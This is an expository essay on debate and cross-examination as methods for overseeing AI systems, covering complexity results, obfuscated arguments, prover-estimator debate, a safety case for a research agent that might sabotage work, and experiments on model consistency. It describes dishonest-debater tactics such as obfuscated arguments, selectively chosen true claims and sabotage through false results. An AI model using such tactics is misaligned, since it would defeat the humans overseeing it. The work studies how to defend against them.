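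The honest debater asks what the ledger looked like after half the transactions. The dishonest debater can't write out a million balances, so it gives a short description that fits many ledgers. This vagueness does little harm in the first round if both sides know exactly what the ledgers at the beginning and end are supposed to contain. The middle ledger that follows from the beginning must differ in at least one balance from any middle ledger that leads to the false ending. The honest debater asks for one such balance, then challenges whichever half of the transactions is inconsistent with the answer.

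In later rounds, the ledgers at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be vague descriptions. Exponentially many readings of the middle description may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even though none fits both. The dishonest debater can choose a reading after seeing which half is being challenged. Barnes and colleagues argue that the honest debater then cannot find the flaw with a polynomial number of questions.

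Copies of the dishonest debater taken at the start of the debate remove that choice. If the honest debater asks a copy for the balance of account 812 after 500 million transactions, the copy does not know which half of the transactions is in dispute. If copies usually give the same balance for the same account at the same point, their usual answers define a complete series of ledgers, which nobody has to write out. The series begins correctly and ends incorrectly, so at least one transaction in it must be wrong. The honest debater can predict the answers, so it can steer the debate to a wrong transaction in about 30 halvings, and the judge then reads only the few balances involved. If the dishonest debater gives different balances, the honest debater can quote the copies against it.

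The same reasoning covers problems in NEXP, where the solution is too long to write out. For example, a map might have 2¹⁰⁰ regions and a short rule that determines which regions touch. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match. Bob may ask one copy of Alice for the colour of one region and a second copy for the colour of a neighbouring region.

If no such colouring exists, some two neighbouring regions must have the same most common answer from the copies. Bob, who has unlimited ability, finds such a pair and quotes the two answers. Even if the copies vary their answers, the most common of three colours comes up at least a third of the time, so ten attempts would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If a colouring does exist, an honest Alice is safe as long as her copies all use the same one, such as the first valid colouring in alphabetical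 order.

This resembles an older theorem, MIP = NEXP, about a verifier who questions several provers that cannot communicate. In both, isolation makes it harder to adjust one answer to fit another. A single prover who had just called one region red could choose a different colour for its neighbour, but an isolated prover doesn't know which other region the verifier has asked about.

Without an opponent, however, the verifier has to find the matching neighbours itself, and there may be only one such pair on the whole map. In the proof of MIP = NEXP, the provers therefore answer questions about an algebraic encoding of the solution, which spreads the effect of a single error so widely that random questions will probably reveal it. Like sum-check, this requires a mathematical description of the whole computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026)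 notes that MIP = NEXP also fails to relativise. If Bob points to the error, the encoding is unnecessary, because the judge can check that error with the oracle as long as the query is short enough to read.

### Debaters with limited computing power

No AI system can search a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest side can win with far less computation than its opponent uses, which gives a precise meaning to the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

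They define a debate with cross-examination as one where both debaters and the verifier can question independent copies of either debater, and the verifier can read selected parts of the transcript.

Two of their theorems show what cross-examination adds. Suppose a computation takes *T* steps, uses memory *S*, and queries the human-judgement oracle with questions of length *l*. In the table, O(…) gives the growth rate, ignoring constant factors.

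| | Without cross-examination (Theorem 5.1) | With cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Verifier's time | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | A constant number | A constant number |

Without cross-examination, debater A states the full contents of the memory halfway through the computation, debater B chooses a half to dispute, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left. The verifier reads about log *T* snapshots of the memory, where *T* is the number of steps. With cross-examination, A writes out the whole computation, B names a step that A got wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation with a billion steps, a memory of *S* = 1 million units and questions of *l* = 1,000 characters, *S* log *T* is about 30 million and *l* log *T* is about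 30,000.

The second protocol binds A without questioning a copy, because A has to write down every step before learning which one B will pick for the verifier to read. A copy that answers without knowing the later debate is bound in much the same way. Copies become necessary when the computation is too long to write out, as it is for the map colouring.

The protocols also work when A proposes its own solution to a problem, provided that people could, at least in principle, check A's reasoning by reading all of it. The debaters must also predict accurately what people would say at each step. The protocols save human labour because only the verifier's questions go to real people. A correct answer here is whatever the oracle's answers lead to, so if people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, an honest debater will defend their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave errors of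 this kind as an open problem.

### Human judgements that vary

People often disagree, so a single answer from the oracle may not settle a question. One of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where the instructions exclude studies with clear flaws. Experts may differ over whether a study has one. They therefore let the oracle say "yes" with some probability, and designed a protocol that builds up the computation one bit at a time:

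1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, it says that 75 per cent of raters would find a certain study flawed.
2. A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no greater than A's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Since 0.3 is less than 0.75, the review treats the study as flawed.
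4. If B thinks that A's probability is wrong, it stops the debate. Otherwise they go on to the next bit.
5. If B stops the debate, the verifier puts the disputed question to the oracle many times. A wins if the proportion of "yes" answers is close enough to its stated probability, and B wins if it is not.
6. If B never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the last bit as the answer.

The copies in the second step prevent either side from controlling the outcome. If B could see A's number before choosing its own, B could produce any sum it wanted. When neither can see the other's number, the sum is random as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

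A could still bias every probability by an amount too small for the verifier to detect, and the effects might add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if two oracles never differ by more than δ in the probability of a "yes" to any question, the probability that the computation outputs 1 differs by less than *K*δ between them.

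When the computation consists of one question and its output is the answer, *K* is about 1. *K* is much larger when a contract passes only if all 1,000 of its clauses are approved. If every approval is certain, the contract always passes, but if each has a probability of 0.999, it passes only about 37 per cent of the time. Changing each approval's probability by 0.001 changes the contract's probability of passing by more than 0.63, so *K* must be over 630.

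The number of times the verifier consults the oracle depends on *K* and not on the length of the computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as constant when *K* is. They set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the number of samples to

*r* = 192*d*² log 100.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million judgements, taking the logarithm as natural, which matches the error bound in the proof. At one minute per judgement, settling a single disputed step would take about 166 years of full-time work. For the contract with *K* = 630, it would take nearly eight trillion judgements. Because the number of judgements grows with *K*², the protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

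A practical version could need far fewer than 19.9 million judgements, since a standard normal approximation gives about two million for the same precision, and the verifier needs them only if B stops the debate. Even two million is far too many, so the theorem shows that the number need not grow with the length of a computation, but not that the method is practical. The guarantee is also modest. A wins with probability at least 3/5 when it is right and at most 2/5 when it is wrong, and making the result more reliable means repeating the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and advise readers to trust the constants in that version.

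### How much the judge has to read

The time a judge needs also depends on how much of the debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly.

Suppose a computation consists of *s* simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one whose result does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads log₂ *s* bits for the number of that operation and three more for Alice's result and the two inputs, or about 23 bits in total for a million operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although Bob points to an error without questioning any copies.

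The verifier's reasoning is also a computation, so the debaters can apply the same method to it. Alice writes out what the verifier would have calculated after reading the whole debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a debate can settle with the verifier reading only O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a limited amount of advice for each length of question. The verifier therefore needs to read very little to judge any problem that an ordinary debate can settle.

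The number of readings can't be much smaller than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the verifier must be able to reach any of them, and with *k* yes-or-no readings it can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places. For a question of a million bits, it needs about 20 readings. Choosing places at random would save at most about three readings.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that about 20 readings are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic, because the O(log *n*) in their theorem leaves out a constant factor. If the verifier's original calculation took *n*² operations, the method would need about 43 readings. That is still very few, and it will be hard to prove that any problem whose solutions are easy to check needs many more. A proof that such a problem needs log₂ *n* + 6 readings would also show that computing it takes at least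 8*n* operations, but the best lower bound anyone has proved for such a problem is about 5*n*.

These numbers count bits, and a bit may be much easier to check than a question that calls for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total would change if the verifier also had to consult people about values. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake, and Alice's written calculation may be as long as the whole computation.

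### Questioning without an opponent

The contract with one bad clause shows that questioning a single prover cannot work for every problem. Chen and colleagues found that it can work when the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. A prover who defends a false result must have misreported more than that fraction of the answers. If the fraction is 10 per cent, a verifier who checks 44 answers at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgement more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

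The prover must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer those honestly and lie about the rest. Guan and colleagues enforce this by rewinding the prover. The prover works out an encoded list of all the answers but does not send it. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the prover to its state just after finishing the list, and asks for another. The prover cannot adapt an answer to the other questions, so it does no better than if it had written down the whole list. This is the same idea as questioning independent copies of a debater, except that no opponent chooses the questions.

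Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that used an image classifier, the same kind of judge that Irving and colleagues had used in their experiment with handwritten digits. The largest computation used about 67 million answers from the classifier, and the verifier typically checked about 76 of them. The method was faster than repeating the computation only when there were more than about seven million answers. The guarantee fails if the prover can store a record of earlier questions somewhere that rewinding does not erase.

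A weak judge can expose a dishonest answerer by questioning alone if the problem is robust. But many important human judgements are not robust. Companies and governments have lost millions because of misplaced commas in legal documents, and 76 random checks would almost certainly miss one comma among 67 million characters.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers another way to do without an opponent. If the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, the prover can show that it used genuine answers, and the verifier needn't ask for them again. This works even when the result depends on every answer, so it would cover the contract. It suits laboratory results or a database, where the answers already exist or a machine can produce them. It is less useful for human judgement, because an expert would first have to read and sign off all 10,000 clauses,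 which is the work oversight was supposed to save.

Robustness also matters when the opponent has limited ability. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false report. If Alice had said 50 out of 99, a single false report could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

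In the protocol, Bob can make Alice lose by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her supporting claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it with further claims. If he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has at least a one in 1,024 chance of still facing a falsehood after five levels. Alice and Bob may therefore have to repeat the debate thousands of times to catch Alice reliably.

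Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on such an argument if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by querying the oracle. The limit includes Bob's queries as well as the judge's. If Bob already knows which paper Alice has misreported, he can point to it and the judge needs to check only that one. Otherwise, he has to search for it just as the judge would.

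## False answers that survive consistent questioning

An opponent that has to search for a false claim may never find it, even when it is sure there is one. Elizabeth Barnes had this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water squirts equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

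Cross-examination could not have helped her, because she was arguing both sides and already knew exactly what her opponent meant by every word. She could have fallen back on the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another. Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to decide a single small claim instead, because they thought this was more likely to work when the judge does not understand the subject.

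### Obfuscated arguments

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments of this kind, which they called obfuscated arguments, for every physics question they had been using. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano drew some of these arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it, and saw no easier way to find the mistake than to check every claim. Near the top of the tree, they could not even tell which half to search. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

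They also gave a recipe in formal logic. Suppose the warehouse roof cannot carry the solar panels, and the dishonest debater wants to show that it can. It picks a statement that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, such as that the number of rivets in the roof is even. It then makes two claims:

1. The number of rivets is even.
2. The number of rivets is odd, or the roof can carry the panels.

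If both claims were true, the roof could carry the panels. Exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without counting the rivets. The debater can support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new unknown each time, and only one claim in the latest round will be false. After ten rounds, the latest round contains 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true.

A judge would probably question whether rivets are relevant. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because their uncertain claims were about physics and looked relevant.

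A judge may also be able to recognise some obfuscated arguments by their type. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors, which may take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. If an honest debater knew which half to challenge each time, it could find a factor. Since it can't find one, it has to guess, and it will almost certainly guess wrong somewhere. But it can explain to the judge that factors are hard to find even when they exist, so the failure to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, but they had no comparable explanation to offer for the physics arguments.

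### Why the copies cannot help

When copies of a dishonest debater answer questions consistently, some step of its argument is still false. In an obfuscated argument, however, the honest debater doesn't know which step to attack.

The dishonest debater doesn't know which of the 1,024 claims is wrong either. If the honest debater asks its copies about any one claim, they can all sincerely reply that it is very probably true. Their answers fix what each claim means without showing which one is wrong. Predicting the answers doesn't help, for the same reason. The two debaters are copies of one model, so the honest debater can know everything the dishonest one knows and still not know where the mistake is.

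The opponent could ask a copy whether the argument contains a mistake. The truthful answer is yes, but every copy can say no, and the opponent has nothing to refute them with.

If the judge rejected any long argument that the opponent confidently calls flawed, a dishonest debater would call every long honest argument flawed. Checking a sample of the claims doesn't distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones well, because every claim the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every claim in a dishonest one.

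Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so length is not a reliable warning sign. A physicist may reach an answer quickly using concepts that took years to learn, but need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson. The physicist may also distrust an opponent's argument because problems approached that way usually become messy. That could be a good reason for doubt, but it comes from experience with many problems, which the judge cannot check step by step.

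Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited ability are reliable only when an argument is small enough to check or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors. Doubly-efficient debate accepts the size restriction by having a debater write out the whole argument.

### A small excess in a large count

A counting example from Barnes and colleagues shows why the number of errors matters. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many numbers in an interval of 1,024,000 numbers have some property. They can count exactly in intervals of up to 1,000 numbers, but can only estimate for larger ones, with errors that average zero. Both happen to know the true total is 50,000, but the dishonest debater claims 50,008.

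1. The dishonest debater estimates the counts for the two halves, say at 24,900 and 25,100. These add up to 50,000, which is eight short of its claim.
2. It adds four to each, and claims 24,904 and 25,104.
3. The honest debater knows that the sum is eight too high. But it has only the same estimates, so it cannot tell which half is worse, and it picks one at random.
4. The dishonest debater divides the chosen half in the same way, and spreads the excess of four over two smaller intervals.

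| Halvings | Numbers in the disputed interval | Average excess in the claimed count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024,000 | 8 |
| 1 | 512,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1/128 |

Counts are whole numbers, so an average excess of a half means that about half of the intervals of that size have a count that is one too high. Of the 1,024 intervals small enough to check, only about eight have a wrong count, so the honest debater has about a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching one. If the original interval needed 40 halvings, the chance would be about seven in a trillion.

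These figures assume good estimates. If the estimates are poor, the dishonest debater will give many counts that are too high and others that are too low, and the honest debater is more likely to land on an error. A bigger lie is also easier to catch. If the dishonest debater had claimed 60,240, every small interval would be about ten too high, so the honest debater could choose any half. In general, the honest debater will probably fail when the number of halvings is well above log₂ *k*, where *k* is the excess.

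Copies of the dishonest debater could be made to commit to a count for each of the 1,024 small intervals. To find a wrong count, the honest debater would still have to do the counting itself. If it checked the intervals in random order, it would have to check about 114 on average before finding an error. After 40 halvings, it would have to check about 120 billion.

Whether the excess of eight matters depends on the question. The lie changes the answer if the judge wants to know whether the total is above 50,004, but not if the judge only wants to know whether it is above 40,000.

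### Paying for doubt instead of discovery

In all of these debates, the honest debater loses unless it can point to the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose removing that requirement. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. Leaving out some details, Alice the prover and Bob the estimator proceed as follows:

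1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim in question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply about the claim with the probability Bob gave it before. If the two differ, Alice gains on average if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.
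5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they return to the second step.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, and rewards are larger in later rounds.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims that would all have to be true. One is false, and neither of them can tell which. In an ordinary debate Bob would have to choose one to attack, and would choose wrongly nine times in ten. Here he can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Those statements agree with each other, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. (Had Bob treated the subclaims as independent, they would have implied a 35 per cent chance that the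 conclusion was true, and Alice could have profited from the conflict.)

Alice now picks one subclaim and divides it into ten more, again hiding any error. Bob gives each of these a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say that 99 per cent is too low. If the human judge finds it true, she gains 0.01. One time in a hundred the judge finds it false and she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is, but an obfuscated argument works only because she doesn't know more than he does.

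### Stability and the proof

The danger is that Bob can doubt an honest argument in the same way. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and she knows it. Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false and put each subclaim at 90 per cent, as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim. If he repeats this in the next round, he is off by one percentage point on each smaller claim, and by the last round his probabilities will hardly differ from a human's judgement.

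Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. For the ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

A claim about what most studies find can be more stable. If 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Bob would have to give each favourable study a 25 per cent chance of being wrong to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 4 whenever two thirds of the studies are favourable, however many there are. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that Bob cannot gain by starting with a large error and gradually reducing it.

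With *d* levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Against any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to that same amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has few subclaims.

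If Alice answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, she can expect at most about 80 per cent of the honest reward, so she does best to answer correctly. Bob is protected against a dishonest Alice even if the argument is unstable. Instability may prevent an honest prover from earning its reward, but a dishonest one still cannot gain from obfuscation.

The result establishes an incentive on average over many questions, but does not ensure that the judge will get any particular debate right. The incentive can also be weak. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest reward is 1/4,096, so a developer would need on the order of a thousand debates to see a useful training signal. That still compares well with ordinary debate, where an opponent guessing among ten subclaims at each of five levels would find a single error once in 100,000 debates. But when every subclaim must be true, as in long mathematical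 proofs, ρ is as large as the number of subclaims and the advantage disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs by machine instead.

The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but does not show whether training would find one.

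Alice could make an unstable argument more stable by offering several pieces of evidence for each claim and going with what most of them support. This helps only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which the protocol can't check. Ten load tests on the warehouse roof provide little more evidence than one if the engineer used the same faulty gauge for all of them. Safety as well as usefulness would then depend on the assumption that the evidence is independent.

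### A safety case with a blank box

At least one proposal for using debate on advanced systems relies on this protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate and continue training it during use. The safety case makes four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent will stay that way in use, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

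The second part holds only if a debate reaches the same answer as an enormous computation that explores every argument and counterargument. Obfuscated arguments would make the two answers differ, because the full computation would expose a false step that the debate would miss. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished, to rule out such arguments. Their case therefore also depends on stability, but they leave the box for evidence of stability blank in their diagram. They say that the sketch cannot yet support a strong argument that a system is safe.

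Buhl and colleagues point out another cost of switching to prover-estimator debate, which is that, unlike cross-examination, it doesn't stop a debater from changing the meaning of a term between subclaims. In the final round, Alice does have to give the underlying evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, much as an independent copy would. This prevents her from changing the evidence to suit how the debate has gone, but it doesn't establish what she meant by "the whole roof" three rounds earlier. Buhl and colleagues hope that somebody will combine the two protocols. Until then, a designer has to choose between protection against shifting meanings and against errors that nobody can find.

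### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover divided a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose where to continue. Larger commercial models were used in place of human judgement, with a majority vote over several checks.

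The prover and the estimator both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gives a subclaim and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of the debates. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth, which fits the theory's assumption that Bob responds well to whatever Alice currently does. They repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters.

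Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its errors varied widely between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent even though it could see the passage.

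Guan and Hou are right that this does not refute the theory. The theorem assumes an estimator that responds almost as well as possible. Its guarantee to honest provers also assumes a stable argument in which the prover can answer every subclaim. Their models met none of these conditions. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and did not test deliberately hidden errors, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

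Guan and Hou's experiment does illustrate that a good estimator can exist without the training method producing one. The estimator failed to improve even though they gave it the answers to the subclaims during training, which is more help than would be available on questions that people cannot check. But they go too far in attributing the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and the training method rather than to scale. Models that cannot write relevant subclaims would fail under almost any debate protocol. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations, so a fairer test would need much more computing power and a prover that can already break down an argument sensibly.

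### True answers chosen to mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. Suppose the engineer ran twelve load tests on the warehouse roof and three failed. The dishonest debater describes only the nine that passed. Its copies describe them in the same way, and the engineer's records confirm every detail.

Suppose a sound roof passes each test 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 70 per cent of the time, and the judge initially considers the two equally likely. A judge who thinks the nine passes are all the evidence should be 94 per cent confident that the roof is sound. A judge who hears about all twelve tests, including the three failures, should be about 7 per cent confident.

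Questioning works well here if somebody knows what to ask. An opponent who has read the records can ask how many tests failed, and the copies must either say three or tell a lie that the records expose. A judge questioning a consultant alone may not think to ask, just as the lawyer who questioned Bronston did not notice that he had given a true answer about the company and left himself out.

A false answer is harder to expose when no single fact is missing. The dishonest debater might say that the roof has carried heavy snow for thirty winters. This is true, but the panels would add a permanent load on top of the snow. If the rules require the honest debater to dispute one claim, it has no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let debaters argue about which answer the claims in a round support together. The honest debater can then accept the claim about snow and explain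 why it doesn't settle whether the roof can carry the panels.

One sentence is enough to explain the point about snow. But if a debater has selected 200 true claims from many thousands, the judge would have to consider the whole selection to see what was wrong with it, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Who sets the terms of the argument also seems to matter. Barnes and colleagues found that debates went better when the honest debater built a case than when it could only attack a compelling case from the dishonest debater. Their rule that both sides must make a case lets the honest debater present the twelve tests before anyone asks about them, but it also gives the dishonest debater as much space to present its nine.

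Holland and colleagues found that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debater conveys, so even a debater that defends the right answer has choices of this kind. Buhl and colleagues face this problem with the papers their research agent would write. They propose debating whether a finished paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative, but they accept that a paper could pass and still mislead through its framing. Debating each of the agent's actions while it prepares the paper should catch some misleading framing, but could still miss a series of choices that each look harmless, such as which experiment to run first or which result to put in the summary.

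## Whether language models keep a position under questioning

An opponent who asks copies of the debater in the warehouse example what it meant by "the whole roof" assumes that the debater meant something specific. A person who used those words would usually have had a particular roof in mind, but a language model writes one word at a time, based on the preceding text, and may have settled nothing beyond the words it has already written. In that case, its copies would make up a meaning when asked.

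### A word that nobody chose

A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues described a word-guessing game in which one player claims to be thinking of a word. Whenever the guesser gets close, that player can switch to another word that fits every answer so far. The player can also choose no word at all and always give the answer that rules out the fewest words.

Suppose the guesser has narrowed the word down to bake, cake, fake, lake, make, rake, take or wake, and tries the first letters in that order. A player who picked one of the eight at random will say "no" three and a half times on average. A cheat says "no" seven times, until only "wake" is left, and then claims to have picked "wake", which fits every answer. An honest player would give the same seven answers one time in eight, so a single game doesn't expose the cheat, but a long run of games would.

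Language models seem to play twenty questions without choosing an object, even when no one has told them to cheat. The model is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it instead makes each answer fit its earlier ones, which leaves many objects possible. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the guesser then has the model generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. They argue that this could not happen if the model had thought of an object at the start.

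Shanahan and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not count how often the object changes. They also suggest an easy fix: having the model record its object in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible conversation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) repeats the general view. It describes a model that maintains a distribution over possible characters and a user who can go back and take the conversation down another branch.

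*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a version of the game for teaching students about language models and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions. In Wheeler's story, party guests agree not to choose a word. Each may answer as they like, as long as they have in mind a word that fits all the answers so far. The guests stay consistent because they hear one another. Since independent copies of a debater don't hear one another's answers, questioning them separately can reveal that the debater had not chosen a position.

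However, debate doesn't require a hidden thought behind the words. Under the OpenAI rules, a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it. A model has a position in this sense if copies of it, asked at that point what it meant, nearly always give the same answer.

### Tests of an unstated choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, gave 17 models a conversation in which the model had supposedly just thought of a whole number from 1 to 10. For each of the ten numbers, they asked 200 times whether it was the chosen one, starting from the same point in the conversation each time. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its rates of saying "yes" to the ten numbers should add up to 100%.

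Seven of the models, including GPT-4.1, never said "yes" to any number. The total was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When models did say "yes", they most often said it to 7, which people also favour.

A model can total 1 without having chosen a number. If it said "yes" to each of ten numbers a tenth of the time, its total would be 1, but if ten copies were each asked about a different number, exactly one would say "yes" only 39 per cent of the time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o totalled 1.085 on numbers up to 10, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.005 for numbers up to 40.

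The test is also rather unfair because the model had no chance to choose a number. The researchers wrote the line in which it claims to have thought of one.

In another test, Huang and colleagues asked a model to imagine an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing the object with familiar things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They ended the game if the model contradicted itself. GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200 games, most often after 30 to 40 questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in all 200. They take this as evidence that the models have no object in mind and can only check each answer against their earlier ones.

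The study's control experiment suggests another explanation. When every question named the object, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. When it was also given a ranking of the reference objects by size, weight and so on, it contradicted itself in 145. Most of the contradictions therefore cannot be due to the model not having chosen an object. A model told that the object is a guitar can still be wrong about whether a guitar is longer than a baseball bat, and one such mistake is enough to produce a contradiction. An honest debater that faced hundreds of questions would have the same problem.

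Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, ran a better test, in which a model hosted a game of hangman against a simple program that guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into separate branches, each in effect an independent copy of the model. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all of them fitted the game so far. The model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the rest.

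Another test was a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with an illness that a medical student has to identify. Each model played each game 50 times. With access only to the visible conversation, the models passed between 2 and 26 per cent of the time.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, typically denied every candidate, including the one it had revealed. The larger GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in hangman. In a debate, a judge would probably see the denials as evasion and the multiple confirmations as a contradiction, but nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, and they had no false claim to defend.

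### What hidden reasoning changes

Before answering, many recent models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see, and a model could choose its word there. But standard chat systems discard this reasoning after each turn, so the model no longer has the word when the next question comes. Baldelli and colleagues found examples of this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running models from late 2025. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because the system would still discard its reasoning.

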